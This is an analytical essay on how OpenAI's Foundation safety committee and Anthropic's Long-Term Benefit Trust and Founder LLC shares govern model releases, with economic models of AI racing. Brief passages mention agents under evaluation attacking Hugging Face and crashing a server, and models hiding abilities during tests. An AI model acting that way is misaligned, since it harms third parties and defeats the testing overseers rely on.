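3. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release. It recommends giving the model only to security companies that OpenAI has vetted.
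4. The chief executive, or someone he has chosen to decide for him, accepts or rejects the recommendation. Altman could approve a release to everyone.
5. The committee can let that decision stand, limit the release to the vetted companies after all, or halt it.

Commercial pressure can affect every step before the committee acts. Members of the advisory group work for OpenAI and probably own shares in it, and the framework tells them to keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive is responsible for the company's growth. The committee may be the least exposed to this pressure, but it acts last, when a launch date may be set and customers may be waiting. An objection would be less disruptive at the testing stage, but the committee can raise one then only if someone tells it what the tests have found.

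The procedure is less clear for the most dangerous models. The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold, and it began releasing the model two days later.

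Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards for Astra instead of applying standards it had already written. OpenAI could reply that it paused some of the work on Astra and specified stronger protections before releasing it, which is roughly what the framework calls for. But a company that writes a standard when its model is nearly finished has a strong reason to write one that the model can meet.

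Only some of OpenAI's promises have legal force. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union, but said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain points out that violating the new framework could bring penalties under SB 53, but that it leaves out some of the older one's stricter commitments, including the one to stop development at the Critical threshold. The committee may be the only body that can hold the company to those commitments.

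### Evidence of the committee at work

When the restructuring took effect, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence has since come from Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

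His testimony shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Waiting two days for a missing test result would be ordinary diligence, whereas a two-month delay that lost OpenAI a large customer would show that the committee can resist commercial pressure. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

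The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a different limitation, because the agents were models under test, not released products. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have intervened if it knew, but nobody outside OpenAI has established whether it knew. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

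The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September, Not For Private Gain could find no public sign that they had any staff of their own. The Foundation had hired people to run its grant programs but had no chief executive. In court, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". But under the California memorandum, the company must provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The Foundation could ask for 20 engineers to examine models on the committee's behalf, for example, but they would be the company's employees, and the Foundation would have to hire any engineers of its own.

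The committee will probably depend on OpenAI's staff for information, so it matters whether they feel free to speak. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. This is only one side of a dispute, but even a part-time committee could find out whether staff are afraid by asking the remaining safety staff in confidence.

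Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers, and to confirm that they will survive a stock market listing. The Class N share should keep the Foundation in charge of appointments after a listing, unless the Foundation agrees to change the share's terms. The committee's approval right is harder to assess from outside because it depends on a contract that prospective shareholders have not seen.

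## How Anthropic's trust and founder control work

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and owns about a quarter of its shares. Anthropic separates these roles through the Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust"), created in 2023, whose trustees elect directors but have no financial stake in the company. If stopping a release cut Anthropic's value by $75 billion, the trustees would lose no money themselves, and they have no grant budget that would shrink. The Trust's designers hoped it would let Anthropic both earn profits and serve the public, but said the company saw it as "a kind of modest experiment" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)).

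Before its listing, Anthropic also gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a company they own called Founder LLC. The prospectus, which Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026, describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

The case for adding the founders is that the Trust chooses only part of the board and does not vote on most other shareholder business. Without Founder LLC, investment funds could elect the remaining directors and might support a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points to Twitter, whose directors had to choose between resisting Elon Musk and their duty to accept his high price (HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*). The directors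 of a public benefit corporation may consider factors other than price. Founder LLC adds stronger protection against a takeover, because a bidder who bought every publicly sold share would still have only 49.9% of the votes.

Anthropic says it uses this kind of freedom well, citing its decisions not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, and to limit access to Mythos Preview. It made both decisions before the founders had their special share, so they don't show that Anthropic needed the share. But Anthropic was then a private company that could choose its investors, which it can no longer do.

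### Five kinds of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Three of them carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
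| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic Class N shares, which have no vote, so they cannot use their large holdings to vote on decisions at a company that buys their computing capacity. A Class N share becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer, so the partners can still sell at full value.

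Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has also set aside about 5% of its stock, or 846.8 million Class N shares, for a Public Benefit Fund. The shares are worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund will have more to spend if its company grows, but unlike the Foundation's directors, it cannot use its shares to push for growth.

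### The seventh seat

The board has seven seats. Class A and Class F shareholders vote together on three of them, so the founders can decide who fills those seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two, and Daniela also chairs the board. The Trust elects the other four directors, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, based on an early copy of the filing.

HeadTopics describes a weaker Trust that elects three directors by itself and nominates a seventh, who could break a tie. Appointing or removing that seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which HeadTopics expects the founders to control.

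Both accounts may be right, since the Trust could formally elect four directors but need the committee's approval for one of them. That would also fit NDTV Profit's statement that directors elected by the Trust fill a majority of the authorized seats. HeadTopics used AI to help compile its article, which contains small errors, such as giving the founders 51% of the votes, but a detail as specific as the consent rule seems less likely to be a mistake. Reuters also reported, in a story carried by KSL, that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, which would normally consist of independent directors.

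The Trust probably controls three board seats outright and shares control of a fourth with the founders. If so, its majority depends on the founders having accepted the deciding director, whereas outright control of all four seats would let it replace that majority whenever it wanted. Anthropic's description of the Trust as electing a majority of the board would be accurate in both cases.

### The trustees

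The Trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the newest, Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who was on one of the teams that discovered the universe's expansion is accelerating.

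The trustees choose one another, own no Anthropic shares and take no salary, according to *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post and therefore a weak source. If the trustees choose their successors, neither investors nor founders can fill the Trust with allies. But nobody outside the Trust can easily correct a poor choice, and trustees may be slow to fill a vacancy. An online post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, complained that the Trust had not replaced Jason Matheny, who left in December 2023, or Paul Christiano, who left in April 2024.

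Christiano now sits with Zico Kolter on the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. None of Anthropic's four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees need to know when a company's reassuring summary leaves something out, though they don't need to be able to test a model themselves. Bernanke may be very good at judging whether Anthropic is preparing for mass unemployment but still have to rely on others to tell him whether a model is hiding its abilities during tests.

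The directors the Trust chooses could make up for this. It picked Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 (Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025)). In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Asia Today's *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지*. He now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan is not an AI researcher either, but he comes from an industry in which companies routinely wait years for test results before they sell a product, although a regulator forces them to.

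### How the founders vote

Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote, and the majority decides how to use the Class F share. While all seven are members, any four of them can decide a general shareholder vote, even though four founders together own only about 7% of existing shares.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, so public shareholders decide the outcome. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three to three, and Class A holders favor a proposal by 60% to 40%. The Class F share then also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60% of all votes. Deadlocks will be rare, though, because the founders have stayed together since leaving OpenAI and include a brother and sister.

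A founder who quits, dies, sells too many shares or is dismissed for serious misconduct ("cause") can lose their place in Founder LLC. But according to Lichtenberg, a founder could donate 98% of their shares and keep their vote. If four founders did this, each would have about $400 million of stock left at the offer price, and together they could direct a majority of the votes while owning about 0.15% of the company.

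The share has no fixed expiry date. It begins to expire once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and a 450-day transition follows. The two periods total about 18 months, although the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives a figure of about three years. The Straits Times reports that founders' successors also count towards the minimum of three, so the share could outlast the founders' careers. Control would also become more concentrated as founders left, since two people would form a majority once only three remained.

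When the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought a majority of the voting shares would then need more than one annual election to replace all the shareholder-elected directors. The Trust's share does not expire, so the Trust would then have the most influence over the board.

### Who can overrule the Trust

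When Anthropic was private, a large enough majority of its investors could end the Trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The Trust's designers had arranged for the required majority to rise as the technology became more powerful. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

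Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see a good reason for this "kill switch". The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's also had independent guardians of its mission, and they argue that these guardians harmed both investors and the mission itself. People who lose nothing by a decision are freer to make a foolish one, even if they may also be freer to make a responsible one. If Anthropic's trustees insisted on halting all research after a minor incident, for instance, somebody would need to be able to stop them.

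After the listing, the founders and employees acting together are the ones who can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. They presumably do this through the Class E shares, whose votes NDTV Profit describes only as covering "limited matters". The change protects the Trust from investors, who can no longer outvote the founders. But it makes the Trust less able to restrain Anthropic's own leaders, because the founders it may need to stop are now one of the two groups that can together overrule it.

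The remaining protection depends on how many employees the founders would have to persuade. If senior staff have most of the votes, a few loyal executives could supply a bare majority, whereas requiring the support of 80% or 90% of employees would give worried researchers a veto. The trust agreement also lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough, enforce it. Someone must be able to sue trustees who ignore the Trust's purpose, but the threat of a lawsuit from the company could make a cautious trustee hesitate to confront it.

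### A release the Trust wants to stop

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model like the one in the earlier worked example, and releasing it would add 5%, or $75 billion, to the company's value. Outside evaluators put the chance of a disaster at 3%. All seven founders think the evaluators are too pessimistic and want to release the model in two weeks, but the trustees want to stop them.

The Trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, so the trustees would probably start by objecting in private. The founders can ignore the objection. OpenAI's safety committee could halt the release at this point, but the Trust can't, and it can't dismiss Dario Amodei either. It has to work through the board, which can order him to stop and replace him if he refuses.

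The trustees therefore turn to the directors they chose, whose four votes out of seven would stop the release. But the directors owe their duties to Anthropic and must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, so they may legally conclude that $75 billion is worth a risk they consider small. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety issues. Anthropic's founders need to persuade only one of the four directors. Because they have the engineers who built the model, they can offer a detailed rebuttal of the evaluators' report, which the trustees may lack the expertise to answer.

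If one director sides with the founders, the Trust can try to replace that person. The terms of the seventh seat then become decisive.

| | The Trust fills four seats freely | One of the four needs the committee's consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defector is one of the three directors the Trust fully controls | The Trust replaces them and wins 4 to 3 | The Trust replaces them and wins 4 to 3 if the seventh director agrees |
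| The defector is the seventh director | The Trust replaces them and wins 4 to 3 | The committee refuses consent, and the founders win 4 to 3 |
| The seventh seat is empty | The Trust fills it and wins 4 to 3 | The committee can reject each nominee, leaving the board tied 3 to 3 |

A tied board vote favors the founders, unless the company's rules require the board to approve a release. The executives run the company day to day, so the model is released unless the board forbids it.

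The founders can't use their 50.1% of votes to remove the Trust's directors, but they could ask employees to help them overrule the Trust. If the release raised the share price by 5%, each share would gain $4.15, and the 1.77 billion employee options would gain about $7.3 billion in total. That averages nearly $1.5 million for each of 5,000 employees, though senior staff own far more than junior ones and some of the options may belong to people who have left. But many employees joined because they worry about AI, and some would side with the Trust. The founders would also have to make their case to employees openly, and it would almost certainly leak.

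They could also threaten to resign and take their best researchers with them. Pressure from staff helped return Sam Altman to OpenAI in 2023. The founders would lose more by resigning than he would have, because if at least five of the seven left Founder LLC, the Class F share would begin to expire and the Trust would eventually have no rival bloc. But the threat might still work, because Anthropic's share price could collapse long before those 18 months ended.

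The two-week deadline is the Trust's biggest problem. The Trust could win this dispute if it hears about the model early and its four directors stay united. If it has to find a new director first, the model will probably be on sale before that person attends a meeting. An order to withdraw the model would come too late if criminals had already used it. The Trust seems better designed to change who runs Anthropic over a year or two than to stop one release, unless its directors have already agreed on what would make them say no.

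### The 80% pledge

The founders' pledge to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity reduces how much they personally stand to gain or lose. The shares listed for Dario Amodei at the end of September were worth about $20.4 billion at $83 a share, of which he would keep about $4.1 billion. If a decision upset investors and the share price fell by 10%, his shares would lose $2.0 billion in value, but only $0.4 billion of that would be money he planned to keep.

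Probably no one could force a founder to pay. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if it has already spent money because of the promise, but a general commitment to charitable causes names no recipient who could sue. Investors might have a claim if the founders never intended to keep the pledge when they put it in the prospectus, but a founder could mean it now and change their mind in 2030.

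The founders could make the pledge binding by transferring the shares to charities now. So far, less than 2% of the total listed for Dario Amodei belongs to charitable funds. The founders have a fair reason to wait, since shares that double in value will pay for twice as much charitable work, but for the same reason they also have a motive to pursue growth.

The pledge could make a founder less cautious in one respect. The selfish founder in the earlier example refused any release with more than about a 1.1% chance of disaster, because extra wealth mattered less to them than keeping what they had. Extra donations lose their value much more slowly than extra personal wealth, because there are always more children to vaccinate. A founder who considered only the donations and valued every donated dollar equally would accept a risk of almost 5%.

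But anyone who cares that much about strangers should also care about the strangers a disaster would harm. Founders who gave those losses full weight would stop at about 1%, as society would. The pledge is therefore most reassuring if the founders' concern extends beyond the people they plan to help with their giving. The pledge is some evidence that it does, since few people promise to give away most of a fortune, though the evidence will be stronger once they have paid.

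### The charge of a power grab

The founders' special share was a late addition. The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the Trust and gave the founders no such share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), in which a lawyer compares the seven drafts. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik describes the founders' control as "designed to be impregnable" and says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

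Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters and told Hiltzik that it could not comment because of the rules on what companies may say before a listing, so its side has to come mainly from the prospectus. The company admits there that the arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies, and that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. It also warns that the structure could make it harder to remove directors.

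Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control. High returns also don't show that the public is protected, because a founder can make shareholders rich while putting everyone else at risk.

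Anthropic's better defense is that seven people share the power. Musk alone controls SpaceX, while Dario Amodei needs three colleagues to agree with him. This protects Anthropic against one person's bad judgment or change of heart. It gives less protection against a mistake all seven make, which is more likely because they have worked together for a long time and have nearly identical stakes. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters in a story adapted by HeadTopics that Silicon Valley has echo chambers in which leaders truly believe their work benefits humanity. She said someone in one of these echo chambers might not even ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit.

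If Mowshowitz has read the rules for overruling the Trust correctly, the critics are right that the founders gained power at the expense of both the Trust and investors. Anthropic could have protected itself from a takeover by giving the founders 50.1% of ordinary shareholder votes but no part in any vote to override the trustees. That doesn't prove the founders wanted power for its own sake, since they may sincerely trust their own judgment about AI more than that of a former central banker and a physicist. But an independent body exists to check that kind of confidence. The founders also didn't include a fixed expiry date for the Class F share, which would have answered some of the criticism.

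## The view that profit will win anyway

Critics who expect these structures to fail mostly think that votes and board seats are the wrong things to protect, rather than that the drafting is poor. They say that employees and suppliers can put pressure on a company without voting, that shareholders rarely ask a court to enforce a duty to the public, and that competitors will overtake a company that moves slowly, whoever runs it. Any one of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

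### Employees and suppliers who own shares

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a company with a social purpose gradually abandons it for profit, which they called "amoral drift." Their theory starts with a takeover in which a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it expects to make more money by polluting. A shareholder with one vote in a million may dislike pollution, but she knows her vote won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible and sells. Directors who want to stay in control expect this and pollute first. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value.

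Hart and Zingales suggested protecting a company's purpose with charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, or boards like those of charitable foundations. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all three. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that the two companies were defending against the wrong people.

An AI company needs scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power. A young company can't pay for them in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in shares. Its employees and cloud suppliers then have a large claim on future profits and can severely damage the company by leaving. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". An ordinary investor has the same claim on profits but is much easier to replace.

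Shares also change how much risk people want a company to take. Suppose a strategy is equally likely to triple a company's value or destroy it. An engineer who receives only a salary gains nothing if it works and loses her job if it fails. If she also owns $3 million of shares, they will be worth either $9 million or nothing, an average of $4.5 million. Fear of losing her job would normally hold her back, but AI researchers can find another quickly.

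The chapter attributes Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 to financial pressure, though it describes this explanation as speculative. Employees' shares had risen enormously in value, and his dismissal threatened a planned sale of them. Altman had also told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

If this account is right, Anthropic achieved little by giving Amazon and Google shares without votes, because those companies' influence comes from the computing power they provide. Employees may even have gained formal power, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing them and the founders together to overrule the Trust.

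Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies, in a Harvard Business Review article soon after Altman's dismissal. His earlier research gives a more general reason for doubt. In 2020 he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that executives who are free to consider employees and communities will seldom do so at shareholders' expense, because the executives' own pay and careers depend on shareholders. The two then worked with Kobi Kastiel to study more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms under state laws that let directors consider interests other than shareholders'. The directors bargained for shareholders, executives and themselves, but got very little for anyone else.

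Tallarita discussed Anthropic's prospectus on a podcast nine days before its shares began trading. One topic was what would make a commitment to safety last when it was in "stark tension with profit", according to Frazier's (2026) summary in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reported that Sarah Kreps of Cornell expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The private equity study suggests why inexpensive precautions are weak evidence of a company's commitment. Directors in those sales could have asked for protections for workers, but buyers would probably have wanted to pay less in return.

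Defenders can reply that superstakeholders don't all want the same thing. OpenAI's employees helped persuade Greg Brockman to stop funding a super PAC, and more than 1,200 people at AI companies signed the July letter. When a company recruits people who worry about AI, those people can also put pressure on it by threatening to walk out.

The chapter's argument also depends partly on AI companies being short of cash. After its listing, Anthropic had more than $200 billion and could pay staff less in shares, although it has reserved about 2 billion shares for future grants. Employees can sell some of their listed shares and diversify their savings, which should make them less desperate to protect the share price. Anthropic also buys computing capacity from several rival companies, so none of them can paralyze it as easily as Microsoft could have paralyzed OpenAI.

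Foundations control many companies in Europe, and the research reviewed in the chapter suggests that these companies are fairly profitable and can keep their missions. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from management but still feel like owners. OpenAI has too little of this distance, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to feel like owners, because they serve one-year terms.

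After the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to TIME. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, so it can't directly set off that kind of revolt. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, called stability "key" but still thought a similar crisis was possible. A critic would say that Anthropic gained this stability by weakening the Trust, which may be safe from employees and suppliers only because it can't do much that they would oppose.

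### Who can go to court

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations, so section 362 of Delaware's corporate law requires them to balance profit against the public interest (Justia, *2021 Delaware Code*, 2021). Later sections of the Delaware Code make this duty hard to enforce.

Under section 365, directors owe no duty to the people their company affects. They meet the balancing requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance, unless it would in an ordinary company. A founder with $20 billion of shares who votes on a profitable release has a conflict of interest in the everyday sense, but the statute generally does not count the shareholding as one.

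Under Section 367, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together, can sue over the balance. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Delaware sets no such minimum for comparable suits against ordinary corporations, according to the online legal casebook H2O.

Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to sue. Before it, a plaintiff needed 2% of the company, worth about $19 billion at the May valuation. A plaintiff now needs $2 million of shares, or about 24,000 at the offer price. OpenAI is still private, so a plaintiff would need about $25 billion of shares at its November valuation. The Foundation and Microsoft own that much, and Brockman probably does too, but none of them is likely to sue.

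No shareholder appears to have won a case of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found very little public litigation over how directors had pursued a company's purpose, and courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest. There are also few precedents among listed companies. The best-known listed public benefit corporations include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, both far smaller than Anthropic.

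Suppose Anthropic's directors approve the release from the earlier example, which has a 3% chance of disaster. If they have read the evaluators' report and listened to the founders' reply, they will probably win if someone sues. Most shareholders wouldn't sue anyway, because they would be asking a judge to reduce the value of their own shares. The Trust has a similar weakness. Long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees, but according to the chapter, they are likely to sue trustees who harm the company, not those who allow something dangerous and profitable.

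However, a campaign group could now buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue. The group would probably lose, but if the case got past the early stages, it could force the company to hand over internal documents. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made Brockman's diary public even though Musk lost.

Defenders of public benefit corporations value the law mainly because it lets directors turn down a profitable but harmful course without losing a shareholder lawsuit. The chapter answers that directors of ordinary corporations already have most of this protection. That answer is good for everyday decisions such as postponing a model, but weaker for a takeover bid like Musk's for Twitter. The protection also helps only if directors want to use it, which depends on who appoints them.

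OpenAI has a stronger defense against this view on enforcement than Anthropic does. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue OpenAI without owning shares, and the conditions they imposed require directors to ignore profit on safety questions. Anthropic was never a charity and has no such agreement with a state, so its public benefit duty depends more on the people who run the company.

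### A race between companies

Even a board that ignored shareholders would have to worry about competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Shifting resources from speed to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe, but it delays AGI and makes the firm less likely to reach it first. A catastrophe hurts every firm, including those that were not racing.

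If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed and the AGI they eventually build is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

Some invented figures show how that can happen. Suppose the winner gains $1 trillion if all goes well, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $400 billion. With N equally matched firms, AGI is worth this much to each of them on average:

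0.7 × $1,000 billion ÷ N − 0.3 × $400 billion.

Each firm has an expected gain of $230 billion if there are two firms and an expected loss of $32.5 billion if there are eight. But if one of the eight drops out and the others carry on, it loses its chance of winning and still faces the catastrophe, which raises its expected loss to $120 billion, so it keeps competing. In this example, the expected value of AGI to each firm becomes negative once there are six firms. The outlook in the researchers' model is worse in one respect, because the risk also rises with the number of firms.

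Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, more resources make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both safety and speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with two companies but reduce it in one with ten.

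Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how large the pressure to race might be. He asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the risk before a company accepted it. A single rule for the whole industry would accept the month if the reduction, V, was at least the monthly discount rate r. A company in a race accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

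where N is the number of companies, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The term Nr is larger than r because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The rest of the formula is the prize that a company could take from its rivals. With Gan's figures for three companies, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

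In Gan's example, racing companies develop AI that surpasses human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. But the 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan chose κ to make his companies race at that speed. The result therefore shows how strong the pressure would have to be to produce such a race, but it doesn't measure how strong the pressure is in reality.

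### Leaders with no shares

Neither model includes executives' personal holdings. Companies race because winning is valuable, and it would be just as valuable if a charity owned every share. Leaders who care only about preventing a catastrophe might still hurry if they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

Imagine two companies whose leaders own nothing. Each side thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if it gets to AGI first and 30% if the other does, and each is equally likely to win. A company that rushes while the other stays careful raises its chance of winning to 80%, but makes its own AI two percentage points more dangerous. The leaders of either company would see these overall risks:

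| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We are careful | 25.0% | 29.6% |
| We rush | 23.6% | 27.0% |

Rushing looks safer to each company whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up at 27%, which both consider worse than the 25% they started with.

The result depends on each company believing it is the safer one. If each thought a careful rival was also at 20%, rushing would only add to the danger, so neither would have a reason to rush. Taking away the leaders' shares might make them judge their rivals more fairly, but pride and years of work on a product could still make them overrate their own company.

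### Why competition does not always win

The best reply to this argument also comes from economists. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms face a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

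When this danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leading firm stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, they may race or hold back. So selfish firms can restrain themselves without a government if the danger to their own profits is large enough.

Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint becomes easier if firms take harm to outsiders into account. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are supposed to make their companies do this. In some cases, a little more concern for outsiders would be enough to make restraint the better choice, even if some competitive pressure remained.

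Leaders also have to recognize the danger. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved enough of the safety problem to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But secrecy makes restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap between building an AI model and revealing it lets a firm gain a larger lead before its rival can respond.

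Economists disagree about what happens when one company slows down by itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what a company keeps if it loses. With his main figures, a small slowdown has no effect on rivals, while a larger one slows them but reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds everyone. On either account, Anthropic's six-week delay could have done some good, but probably less than an agreement would.

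### What critics would change instead

Many critics would rather change the incentives than rely on a board to resist them. Their proposals affect different people.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash pay for safety staff | They no longer profit from a release | The company's reward for releasing |
| Deferred pay | They lose money if harm appears later | Harm that appears after the payment |
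| Outside audits | Companies find it harder to hide or misjudge a risk | The reward for finishing first |
| Liability | The company pays for harm to outsiders | Harm greater than the company can pay for |

An evaluator who owns $5 million of shares earns $250,000 from a release that adds 5% to the company's value. If the company pays her in cash instead, she neither gains nor loses from the release. If it also promises her $2 million in five years, which she will lose if the model causes serious harm, then approving a release with a 3% risk of such harm costs her $60,000 on average. The deferred pay gives her a reason to be careful, but also a reason to hide an accident until the money arrives. Fixed-fee agents in the E-Settle experiment were still biased towards their clients, however, so neither arrangement would make her fully impartial.

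*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes giving all employees more shares after three years if the company has met its safety goals and fewer if it has not. Whoever measured safety would have great power over employees' pay, so the chapter suggests having an outside body, such as the Trust, judge whether the goals were met. It also notes that three years is too short for dangers that take a decade to appear, but that a much longer wait would drive recruits away.

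Another of its ideas is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would then own less of the company, so they would have a reason to defend the mission. Anthropic's notes with Broadcom instead give the company a reason to pursue revenue, since they become more expensive if it misses its revenue conditions. The main objection to such mission-linked loans in the chapter was that private startups couldn't reach enough public-spirited investors. Anthropic now sells its shares to the public, so it could find out whether those investors exist.

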